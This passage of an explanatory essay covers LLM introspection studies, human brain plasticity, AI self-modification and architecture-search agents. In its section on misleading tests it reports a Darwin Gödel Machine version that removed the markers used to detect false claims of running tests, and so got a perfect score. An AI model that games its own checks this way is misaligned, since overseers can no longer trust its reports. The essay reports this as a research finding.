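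Another experiment relied less on the model's tendency to report strange thoughts. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model apologised and called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier computation, but a researcher could fool that check, and the invented reasons are grounds for caution about the rest of what it says.

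Ely Hahami and colleagues repeated the injection test two months later on Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model. This model also succeeded 20% of the time, so the ability doesn't require a leading model. But its performance collapsed when they changed the form of the question, for instance by asking it to pick the concept from a list. It was better at judging the injection's strength, choosing correctly among four levels up to 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model might do this by detecting how disturbed its activity is, without identifying the cause.

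In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 70B to predict how it would behave in imaginary situations, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. This is good evidence that Llama had some information about itself that wasn't in the training examples, but its advantage disappeared on longer and more complicated tasks. Even when a model can predict what it will do, it may not be able to explain how it does it.

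None of these tests asked a model to describe its algorithm for adding, let alone its architecture. A model would learn more about both by opening its own files and running experiments, as researchers do. OpenAI tried a version of this in 2023, when it had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in the main processing layers of GPT-2 XL, an older model. Each description was scored by how well it predicted when the neuron would be active, and only about 1,000, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Superposition is a likely reason, since a neuron that takes part in many features has no short description.

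Belinda Li and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2025. They trained models to describe their own features and to predict how changes to their internal activity would alter their answers. Each model was generally better at explaining itself than a different model was at explaining it, even when the other model was more capable. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can use privileged access to its own workings to explain them. But the training required tens of thousands of examples from existing interpretability tools, so a model trained this way can also learn the tools' mistakes.

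## What people can and cannot change in their own brains

People can describe their thoughts and feelings but not how their own neurons are connected. Anyone who wanted to redesign their brain would have to start without that information, and would then face other obstacles.

### Four requirements for redesign

A living human brain falls short on all four requirements that Kaj Sotala set out for a mind running on a computer to modify itself (*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, 2012). Such a mind would have to understand its present design well enough to choose a sensible change, make the change precisely, test it on copies, and discard changes that fail, if necessary by returning to a saved version.

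The best maps of the brain's wiring come from dead tissue. A typical research MRI scan of a living person gives one number for each two-millimetre cube of brain, which would contain about 130,000 neurons at the density of the mapped sample of human cortex.

People are also far from being able to make precise changes to their brains. A surgeon can remove tissue, cut a bundle of axons or insert an electrode, but no tool can add a synapse between two chosen neurons in a living person.

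Nobody can copy a brain to try a change on it first, so doctors test treatments on animals and then on other people. Suppose a trial finds that a treatment raises memory scores by 5 points on average, but individual results range from a loss of 10 to a gain of 20. The next patient still doesn't know whether their score will rise or fall. Testing the treatment on the patient's identical twin wouldn't tell them either, because twins share a genome but not their synapses.

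Whether a change can be undone depends on the method. Most drugs wear off, and a doctor can switch off an electrode. But nobody could replace the tissue surgeons removed from Henry Molaison's brain, and nobody can restore a brain from a saved copy.

### What learning changes

Practice avoids some of these obstacles because the brain makes the changes itself. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for a brain area for reading to have evolved. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Some couldn't read, some had learned as adults, and the rest had learned as children. An area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded more strongly to written words in better readers, including those who had learned late. It also responded slightly less to faces in people who could read. Dehaene thinks reading reuses circuits that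 already recognise shapes.

These circuits may not need visual input. Makin and Krakauer cite a study in which sighted people learned Braille, and the same "visual" word area then became active when they read with their fingers.

The best-known evidence that training changes the brain's structure comes from London taxi drivers, who have to memorise about 25,000 streets to get a licence. In 2000 Eleanor Maguire and colleagues found that the rear part of the hippocampus was larger in 16 drivers than in 50 other men, and the front part was smaller. People with an unusual hippocampus might have been more likely to become drivers, so Katherine Woollett and Maguire later followed 79 trainees for three to four years. The rear hippocampus grew in the 39 who qualified, but not in the 20 who failed and came back for a second scan, or in 31 people who had never trained. The drivers who qualified also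 became worse at one test of visual memory.

An MRI scan can't show whether this growth came from synapses, glia or something else. The drivers chose what to study, but they couldn't control which cells changed or what happened to their visual memory. Their brains kept the same general plan, and the hippocampus still did the kind of work it does in everyone.

### Whether adult brains reorganise

Injury seemed to produce much bigger changes. The somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body in which the area for the face lies next to the area for the hand. In the 1980s Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated fingers from adult monkeys, and the cortex that had responded to the missing fingers came to respond to the fingers beside them. In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues found that touching the face activated the entire hand area in monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm about twelve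 years earlier. According to *The effect of dorsal column lesions in the primary somatosensory cortex*, this discovery opened a new era of research into how injury changes the adult brain.

Makin and Krakauer argued in 2023 that cortical reorganisation doesn't exist. They count a patch of cortex as reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it couldn't perform before, and affects behaviour by doing so. They think that in the usual examples, existing connections grew stronger. In one experiment on mice, for instance, a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex for a single whisker. Neurons in the neighbouring patches that already responded to that whisker became more responsive when researchers plucked all the other whiskers, but no additional neurons started to respond to it.

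They also blame the way researchers draw the maps, which usually assigns each patch to the body part that activates it most. Suppose a patch responds to the thumb with a strength of 10 and to the lips with a strength of 3, so researchers label it "thumb". After an amputation, they can no longer touch the thumb, and the strongest remaining response is the same 3 from the lips. The lips then seem to have taken over the patch, even though it hasn't changed. This can't explain neurons that had no measurable response to the face before the injury. Those neurons may always have had weak connections from the face, suppressed by inhibition that the injury removed.

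*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) tracked the brain's body map in three adults who each lost an arm for medical reasons. Finding them took seven years. Of 18 candidates, six were able to have a scan before surgery and three completed the study. Each had two scans before the amputation and more at three and six months afterwards. One also had a scan after a year and a half, and another after five years. The researchers scanned 16 people with both arms over a similar six months for comparison.

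In the scanner, the participants moved their fingers, lips and toes. After surgery, they tried to move their missing fingers, which all three could still feel. The hand area responded much as before, and the lip area didn't spread into it. The researchers also trained a program on scans from before surgery to tell which finger a person was moving, then tested it on attempts to move the missing fingers. It was right about 90% of the time for two participants. For the third, five years after surgery, it was right 67% of the time, still clearly better than chance. That participant already had poor control of the fingers before surgery. There were some signs that the patterns for different fingers had become slightly less distinct.

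The results are also consistent with a comparison with 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) had already reported finger maps decades after amputation, but had no earlier scans of the same people to show whether the maps had changed.

Ben Godde, a neuroscientist at Constructor University in Germany, isn't persuaded that this settles the matter. In *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, Askham (2025) reports Godde's objection that the participants moved their body parts, while the monkey experiments used touch. An attempt to move can activate the hand area from within the brain. Godde also suggests that the participants' damaged arms might have caused reorganisation before the first scan, and he counts the unmasking of old connections as reorganisation.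 Makin, who led the study, replies that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, so a larger lip area should have shown up. The participants' hand maps were also normal before surgery. But she accepts that other aspects of the map could have changed. Her reply is strong for the lips but weaker for the hand, because nobody can touch a missing hand to test the map the way the monkey researchers did.

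Another objection is that amputation may be the wrong injury to study. Juan de los Reyes Aguilar, who works at a Spanish hospital for spinal injuries, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025) that the sensory neurons from the arm survive an amputation and can keep sending signals. He thinks reorganisation is more likely after a spinal cord injury, because it can cut those signals off. He also says that surgeons had attached the cut nerves to other muscles, but they did this for only one of the three participants.

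Monkeys with spinal injuries show large changes, but these may begin below the cortex. Niranjan Kambi and colleagues studied adult monkeys in which touching the chin had come to activate the hand area of the cortex. Numbing the cortex's normal face area did not stop this response, but numbing a relay in the brainstem did. De Oliveira and Miranda (2014) note in *Are the mechanisms driving somatosensory reorganization cortical or subcortical?* that this contradicts the older view that the cortex drives the change. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys* reports that the thalamus and cortex change in similar ways after such injuries, although the cortex also seems to play some part of its own.

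Damaged nerves can alter the human map too. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used touch to map the fingers of 21 people whose hand nerves had been surgically repaired and 30 uninjured people. The patients' maps were less typical, especially around the middle finger, probably because nerve fibres regrow without guidance and can reach the wrong finger, so a normal cortex receives scrambled input. The map of the uninjured hand was also unusual, which misdirected fibres can't easily explain. Weber and colleagues suggest that the patients may have started to use both hands differently. The researchers found no reliable link between how unusual a map was and how well the hand worked.

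The dispute affects treatment, because Herta Flor and colleagues have argued since the 1990s that phantom limb pain comes from other body parts' representations spreading into the missing limb's cortex. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found no link between this spread and the pain. But *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance*, a 2026 study, reports that enlarged motor maps in two amputees returned towards normal as magnetic stimulation reduced their pain. With two patients, the study can't show that the maps caused the pain.

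There is now good evidence against a wholesale takeover of the adult hand area, though the best of it comes from only three people. Smaller changes are harder to rule out because the scans are coarse. Even if a wholesale takeover did occur, it would give people little control over their own brain architecture, since the changes follow injury and nobody chooses where they occur.

### Drugs, stimulation and implants

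Stimulant drugs change neurons' responses for a few hours, and their benefits for healthy people are small. When Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials in 2020, methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) improved cognitive performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. The larger improvement would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. In a 2023 experiment by Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues, 40 healthy people took stimulants or a placebo and then chose which items to pack into a bag with a weight limit. On the drugs, they put in more effort but chose less well.

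Some drugs also affect wiring. In 2021 Ling-Xiao Shao and colleagues gave mice one dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and the number and size of dendritic spines in the frontal cortex rose by about 10%. Some of the new spines were still there a month later. Psilocybin comes closer to changing connections than a stimulant does, but it acts wherever its receptors are, and nobody can choose which connections form.

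Electrical stimulation is easier to aim. In a 2022 study of 150 people aged 65 to 88, Shrey Grover and colleagues tested weak alternating currents passed through the scalp for 20 minutes a day on four days. Memory for lists of words improved for at least a month. Such a lasting effect probably involves changes in synapses, but it doesn't change the brain's layout. The stimulation also partly made up for a decline with age, so the result is weaker evidence that it could improve a healthy young brain. Deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, reduces the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Symptoms usually return after the current is turned off, so the treatment mainly changes brain activity.

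Implants can also replace a lost input or output. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the ear and stimulates the auditory nerve directly. Makin and Krakauer report that children born deaf can learn to understand speech with one. The implant works best if a child receives it before their first birthday, during a critical period, but children over seven can also gain a reasonable amount of hearing.

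In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported placing 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech in a man whose motor neurone disease had made him very hard to understand. A computer turned the signals into words from a vocabulary of 125,000 with about 97% accuracy. He could communicate at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of ordinary conversation. Such devices depend on the brain keeping stable maps of movement. *Spasticity and Abnormal Tone Regulation After Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2026 review, describes recordings from people paralysed for decades whose motor neurons still had normal preferences for direction of movement.

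The man's implant gave his brain a new output but didn't redesign the circuits that produced the words. It had one electrode for every 340 million neurons in the brain, so it couldn't have read much of the brain's design either. No published trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person remember or reason better than people normally can.

### Genes and the next generation

Gene therapy can already change some brain cells for years. Children with AADC deficiency can't make enough dopamine because they lack a working copy of one gene. Surgeons can inject a virus carrying the gene into the striatum. In the trial that supported the treatment's 2024 US approval, eight of 12 children gained a new motor skill, such as controlling their head or sitting, within 48 weeks. The treatment adds a gene without editing the existing one, and it restores a missing chemical in cells that are already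 connected.

Changing the plan for a brain's growth means acting much earlier. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues gave marmosets a gene found only in humans, and the fetuses developed a larger neocortex with folds that marmosets normally lack. This changed the brain's architecture, but the researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows how it would have affected the animals' abilities. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies born from edited human embryos. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV, not to change their brains.

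Embryo selection doesn't edit anything. Parents who use IVF choose among embryos by a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Suppose a score explains 5% of the variation in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points. About half of the genetic variation lies within families, so the part of the score that differs between siblings has a spread of

15 × √(0.05 / 2) ≈ 2.4 points

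The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an expected gain of 2.8 points. With ten embryos, the gain is only 3.7. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated about 2.5 points in 2019. Companies have since claimed larger gains from better scores, but nobody can fully check those claims until the children grow up. Even a perfect score could only select among brains that the parents' genes might have produced anyway. An adult who uses any of these methods changes a child's brain, not their own.

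### Skull, energy and axons

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed several physical limits on brains that he argues computers could escape. AI Impacts reprinted the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Some of these limits are less strict than they appear.

The skull limits how many neurons a person can have. Living tissue can support a larger brain than ours, since a sperm whale's is about five times as large. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, but a caesarean delivery avoids that limit, and a brain could also do more of its growing after birth. Neither would help an adult. A surgeon could enlarge an adult's skull, but the cortex makes almost no new neurons to fill the space.

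Energy used to be a serious constraint, because a brain needs 20 watts even when a person hasn't eaten. Supplying another 20 watts would take about 410 extra kilocalories a day, which is no problem for anyone with enough food. It would be harder to grow the blood vessels to deliver the energy and carry away the heat.

Signals travel along axons at no more than about 120 metres a second. Bostrom asks how big a brain could be if a signal had to cross it and return within 10 milliseconds. In the 5 milliseconds available each way, it could travel 0.6 metres, and a sphere of that diameter has a volume of

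(π / 6) × 0.6³ ≈ 0.11 cubic metres

or 110 litres, around 80 times the size of a human brain. But few axons are that fast. In axons with a fatty insulating sheath, speed rises roughly in proportion to thickness, by about 6 metres a second for each thousandth of a millimetre. Many of the axons linking the two halves of the cortex are about that thick, so a signal takes around 25 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres.

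An axon 20 times as thick would carry signals at 120 metres a second, but its cross-section would be 400 times as large. Genetic changes might one day give thicker axons to a few pathways where speed matters most. Giving them to the whole cortex would take far more space than any human skull has.

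## Whether machines can redesign their own architecture

A mind that runs as software has no skull or axons, and anyone with access to its files can change it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the early 2000s that an AI could rewrite its own code, and that if this made it a better programmer, it could then find improvements it had missed before. He and others call this recursive self-improvement.

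Sotala gives the example of an AI that improves its pattern recognition and then detects inefficiencies in itself. Removing them frees processing time, which the AI can use to try to find more inefficiencies. People have collectively become more capable by inventing technology and organising themselves better, but the core of the human brain has stayed the same.

In the passage that AI Impacts reprinted, Bostrom points out that someone running a brain emulation could easily add neurons to one area of the cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happened. A designer could also give a machine new modules. People see effortlessly because so much of the brain is devoted to vision, but they have no such machinery for engineering or programming. Yudkowsky suggested a "codic cortex" that would perceive code as the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as people see a blue shirt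 as blue in both sunlight and lamplight, a codic cortex would recognise that two differently written programs do the same calculation. Language models have since learned to program well from examples, without a module designed for programming.

### How present systems compare

A language model is much easier to alter than a brain. An engineer can change one weight among hundreds of billions without changing the others. A copy of the file behaves like the original, so the engineer can test the change on a copy and delete that copy if the test fails. But this requires control of the files, and a released model normally runs on its owner's servers and can't open or overwrite its own weights.

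But Sotala says a mind can choose sensible changes only if it understands its own architecture well enough. A language model can read the code for its architecture in seconds, but that code doesn't explain what the weights do, which researchers understand only in part. Sotala suggests a mind could get round this by making thousands or millions of copies of itself, trying a different change on each, testing them all for a long time and deleting those that didn't improve. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, also argues that some self-modification doesn't require interpretability, since evolution improved brains without understanding them.

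Even a million copies can test only a small fraction of the possible designs. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model divided a network into as many as 20 replaceable parts, with up to eight options for each. That allows up to 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations, of which the search tested at most 160. A system that doesn't understand its design therefore needs some other way to judge which changes are worth trying.

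### Four things a system could change

The code around the model is the easiest part to change. A language model works inside ordinary software that gives it instructions, lets it use tools and stores its notes. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) proposes that AI systems should invent and combine the components of this software themselves. Such a change takes seconds and can help the model without altering its network.

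A system could also change its weights by training. For example, it could write its own practice problems, solve them, and train on the solutions that pass a test. The architecture would stay the same, so this is closer to learning than to redesign.

Changing the architecture of a running model means adding or replacing parts of a trained network while keeping what it has learned. This is the closest equivalent to a person redesigning their own brain.

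Finally, a system could design a successor and train it from random weights. The successor would be more like a child than an improved version of its parent, although the parent could teach it by supplying training examples. If the parent had goals, it would have to consider whether the successor shared them. Sotala says a mind might try to prove that a change leaves its goals intact, or test modified copies intensively. He also warns about wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals. His example is an emulated person who removes the stress of losing friends by creating a delusion that they are still alive, and who might then no longer want to undo the change.

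### Adding a unit without changing the output

In 2015 Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens described Net2Net, a method for enlarging a trained network without altering what it does. Take a network with two inputs, 1 and 2, and two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Unit A has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so its activity is 1.5. Unit B has weights of 1 and −0.25, so its activity is 0.5. The output multiplies A by 0.8 and B by 2:

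(0.8 × 1.5) + (2 × 0.5) = 2.2

Now add a duplicate of A with the same incoming weights, and give each copy half of A's outgoing weight:

(0.4 × 1.5) + (0.4 × 1.5) + (2 × 0.5) = 2.2

The output is the same for any other inputs too, because the two copies always have the same activity.

The larger network can't do anything new yet. Training alone wouldn't help, because backpropagation would change both copies in the same way. Chen and colleagues added a little random noise to make the copies differ. An engineer could also split the 0.8 unevenly, into 0.3 and 0.5, which still gives 2.2. Backpropagation would then correct the two copies by different amounts, so they would start to learn different things.

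An engineer can make a network deeper in a similar way, by inserting a layer that at first passes its input on unchanged. Jeong and colleagues put optional parts of this kind between the main parts of their networks. But they trained each new design from scratch, so these parts preserved the original design but not any learned weights.

Most other changes disrupt a network because training has fitted its weights to one another. Deleting unit B would reduce the output from 2.2 to 1.2. If the engineer instead changed the nonlinearity so that it squares positive sums, A's activity would become 2.25, B's would become 0.25, and the output would be 2.3. That is only 0.1 above the original output, but the gap grows if both inputs double, when the original network gives 4.4 and the altered one gives 9.2. No choice of outgoing weights would make the two networks agree on every input, so the engineer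 would have to retrain the altered one and accept a different function.

A trained model's architecture can sometimes be changed without training it again from scratch. In 2024 Junxiong Wang and colleagues replaced most of the attention layers in trained language models with a different mechanism, reusing many of the old weights. After further training, a version that kept a quarter of its attention layers performed about as well as the original on conversation tests.

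OpenAI had already altered a network repeatedly while training it to play the video game Dota 2. Over ten months, its engineers performed more than 20 "surgeries", many of them to keep up with new versions of the game, and tried to preserve the network's skill each time. They then trained the final design from scratch. Retraining took two months and about a fifth of the computing, and the new network won over 98% of its games against the old one. The second attempt also benefited from everything the engineers had learned during the first, so the comparison doesn't prove that surgery did harm. But it shows that preserving a trained network can take more time and computing than replacing it, provided the training experience is easy to generate again.

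### What automated designers have built

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published the best-known early experiment in neural architecture search in 2017. A controller network wrote descriptions of image classifiers, choosing settings such as the size and number of filters in each layer. A program trained each classifier and used its accuracy as a reward for the controller. The program trained 12,800 designs, using up to 800 graphics chips at once. The best one misclassified 3.65% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, which made it about as accurate as the leading human designs. According to Jeong and colleagues, later methods used much less computing but still searched sets of possible designs that people had defined by hand. The transformer, which other researchers at Google introduced that same year, was not among the designs that Zoph and Le's controller could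 produce.

Language models loosened this restriction because they can write any code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the company's Gemini models to propose changes to a program, while an automatic test scores each version. It sped up one step in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. A model had therefore helped to train its successors, but it did this by making the same calculation run faster, without changing their architecture.

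The saving was small because the step made up so little of the work. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program gains from extra processors, and the same formula applies here. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes n times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

With n at 1.23, a 1% saving means f was about 0.05. Even if the step had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

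The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues also described in May 2025, did change itself. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model inside a program that lets it edit and run code, including the program's own code. It keeps an archive of its versions and generates new ones from them. Over 80 rounds, its success on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The language model's weights and architecture did not change.

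In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-Arch, a system that searched for architectures with better forms of linear attention, which needs less computation than the transformer's method of comparing every pair of words. ASI-Arch proposed designs, wrote the code, trained the networks and analysed the results, drawing on notes from about 100 human papers. It ran 1,773 experiments on networks of 20 million weights. The researchers tested about 150 of the designs at 340 million weights, and 105 of these beat the existing designs in their comparison.

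They then trained five designs with 1.3 billion weights. The best scored 0.97 percentage points higher than DeltaNet, the human design they started from. Mamba2, a strong competitor also designed by humans, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. But most of the winner's advantage came from tests that the system had used during its search. It gained 1.52 points on those tests and only 0.25 on six new ones, a difference small enough that a second training run might remove it. Xu and colleagues also stress that the number of successful designs grew steadily with the number of experiments. This shows that the system kept finding designs that beat a fixed baseline, not that its best design kept improving at the same rate.

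In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, had an agent improve the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. These carried over to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster with all of them applied. Critics said Karpathy had rediscovered older automated methods. He replied that neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. However, the agent was working on a model much smaller and less capable than itself, whose code came to 630 lines.

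In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine basic building blocks into small language models. In this part of the project, called AIRA-Compose, the agents tested designs with millions of weights, and the researchers scaled the best ones up to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion. At 1 billion weights, the 14 resulting architectures consistently beat Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. Two of them improved accuracy on practical tasks by 2.4% and 3.8%.

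In the other part, AIRA-Design, 20 agents had to write new attention mechanisms and training programs. Their best networks came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs on two long-text tests, and one agent beat the published record on Karpathy's task. The agents may be better at combining known parts than at inventing new ones, but the evidence is weak because the two halves of the project used different standards. The first half compared the agents' designs with Llama 3.2, an ordinary model for its size, while the long-text tests compared them with the best human results.

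### An agent that got stuck

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks and 2,400 hours of chip time. They asked it to improve a vision transformer that classifies images. Such models normally compare different parts of a picture, but this one could only compare channels, each of which records one feature across the whole picture. The agent chose its own experiments, wrote the code and interpreted the results.

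The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.67% to 96.59%. About four-fifths of the gain came from its first change, which added a feedforward layer, a standard part of transformers. Progress soon slowed, and only six of the last 29 ideas in the first phase helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points each. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and encouraged it to change code as well as settings. The share of its ideas that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, but the successful ones still added an average of only 0.19 percentage points each.

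Safdar and Saadeldin later moved the agent to ImageNet, where it tried 18 ideas and kept two. Accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%, but the network also grew from 22 million weights to nearly 27 million, so the added size may account for some or all of the gain. The agent wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation on the same design.

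The researchers mainly blame their own procedure, which kept a change only if it immediately beat the current best. Like natural selection, this rule gets stuck when the only route to a better design passes through a worse one. The agent also became cautious after bold ideas failed, even when its instructions allowed another attempt. But this was a single run, and nobody gave the same problem and budget to a human researcher, who might also have got stuck.

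Other systems avoid this trap by keeping designs that aren't currently the best. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) stores every design in a family tree and judges each branch by its best descendants. Suppose one branch has produced designs scoring 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and another has produced four that score 0.5. If only the top quarter counts, the first branch scores 0.9 and gets developed further, even though the second has the higher average. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, this method did better than always building on the best recent design. It began without an example network, but the language model's training data almost certainly described many, because people have been publishing networks for CIFAR-10 since 2009.

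Jeong and colleagues combined a language model with a conventional search. The model quickly found good designs and then stopped improving, so they had it turn its best design into a set of replaceable parts for the search to combine. This reduced the error on one task from 45.08% to 38.71%, but brought no improvement on two of the 17 tasks. The combined system beat published results on 11 tasks, mostly with a single run on each. Some weaker language models could produce a good design but not a usable set of parts.

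People set the goal and the test in all these projects. The table shows how much freedom they left and what each system changed.

| System | Goal and test | Designs it could try | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's search (2017) | Accuracy on small photographs | Settings listed by people | Separate image networks |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Speed and correctness of a program | Any code in the parts people selected | Software for training later Gemini models |
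| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Coding problems solved | Any change to its own program | Its own surrounding code |
| ASI-Arch (2025) | Improvement on DeltaNet, plus a language model's rating | Any code for linear attention | Separate small language models |
| Karpathy's agent (2026) | A small model's score after a fixed time | Changes to one file of code | A separate small language model |
| AIRA-Compose (2026) | Performance of small language models | Combinations of given building blocks | Separate language models |
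| Safdar and Saadeldin's agent (2026) | Accuracy on photographs | Networks that compare only channels | A separate image network |
| AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues (2026) | Performance on 17 tasks | Parts proposed by a language model | Separate networks |
| EvoTreeNAD (2026) | Accuracy, with credit for small size | Any network with the right inputs and outputs | Separate image networks |

None of them changed the architecture of the model that was doing the designing.

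### Tests that mislead

A system can improve a network by trial and error without understanding it, but it depends entirely on its tests. For instance, a language model learns by predicting the next word, and a faulty design may let it see that word in advance. The model then gets excellent scores during training but is useless afterwards. Xu and colleagues could test for this flaw because they already knew what it looks like. They automatically stopped any run with a suspiciously low error. For larger models, they also changed the later words of a text to check that the calculations for earlier words stayed the same.

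In the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have run software tests. They used special markers in its records to detect false claims, but one version got a perfect score by removing the markers. The researchers noticed because they could read the code. A similar change inside a network's weights would be much harder to find.

Large tests are also too expensive to repeat often. Training a language model takes about

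C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Each of ASI-Arch's early experiments used 20 million weights and a billion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^17 operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, roughly 300 million times as much. Even ASI-Arch's final tests used only about a 300,000th of the computing that went into Llama. Sotala's mind with a million copies could test a million changes to its surrounding code fairly cheaply, but it couldn't train a million successors.

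The usual solution is to test many ideas on small models and only the best on larger ones, as Karpathy recommends. This works only if the ranking stays the same as models grow. Suppose design A has an error of 10 that falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in computing, while design B has an error of 9 that falls by only 5%. After the first increase, B is still ahead, with an error of 8.55 against 9. After the second they are almost level, and after the third A is ahead, with 7.29 against 7.72. Researchers who compared them only at the smallest scale would discard A, even though it is the better design at larger scales.

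Something like this happened to Safdar and Saadeldin's agent. It found that mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training pictures, hurt a network of 5.8 million weights. Mixup later raised the accuracy of a network of 22 million weights by 0.77 points. The larger network also had to distinguish 100 categories instead of ten, so size may not have been the only reason for the difference. The agent didn't recheck its earlier findings until people told it to. An agent can easily avoid this mistake by recording the conditions under which each finding held and retesting the most important findings when those conditions change.

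Researchers can also measure how quickly each design improves with scale. Pepe and colleagues report that one of their transformer designs scales 54% faster than Llama 3.2. That is better evidence than a single score. However, their largest designs had 3 billion weights, and the trend may not hold for models a hundred times that size.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small innovations

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated on Hanson's blog how quickly AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky thought one project might find a few deep insights into how minds work, and its AI could then improve itself and pull far ahead of everyone else. He pointed out that small differences between human and chimpanzee brains led to enormous differences in their abilities.

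Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations by many people. He expected an AI's abilities to depend more on a large store of knowledge than on a brilliant architecture. He also expected rival groups to copy or buy each other's improvements, so that no single project would get very far ahead.

Self-improvement depends less on the size of the innovations than on whether each one makes the next easier. Suppose the first improvement raises an AI's research ability by 10 points, and each improvement leads to another that is r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If r is 1, the AI gains 10 points at every step, and if r is greater than 1, the gains get bigger. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out or grows depending on whether each split atom causes, on average, more than one other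 atom to split.

The architecture searches provide little evidence about r. Their gains often shrank, as they did for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, but the agent doing the searching never improved. A better image classifier can't take over the research that produced it. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a real test because its improved versions made the next round of changes. It outperformed a version in which the original agent made every change, which is evidence that self-improvement helped. But the language model inside it stayed the same, so changes to the surrounding code could only make better use of abilities the model already had.

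The history of AI gives some support to both men. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the improvement they could explain came from replacing older recurrent networks with transformers, and this gain grew with the amount of computing. As Yudkowsky might have expected, one change of architecture mattered more than many small ones, but Google published the transformer and its competitors adopted it, which Hanson might have predicted. Because the transformer's advantage grew with computing, the study also suggests that a search confined to small models could miss the most valuable designs.

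### AI systems at work in the laboratories

AI companies can now measure how much of their own research their systems do. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and the work includes much besides architecture. Despite the increase, the company hadn't seen a sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

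Amdahl's law suggests why. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On these assumptions, the pace couldn't double until AI systems had taken over at least half the work. This estimate is rough, because a share of the work isn't necessarily a share of the time, and cheap AI labour might let a company try projects it would otherwise have skipped. But people and chips still busy with the remaining work can slow the whole process.

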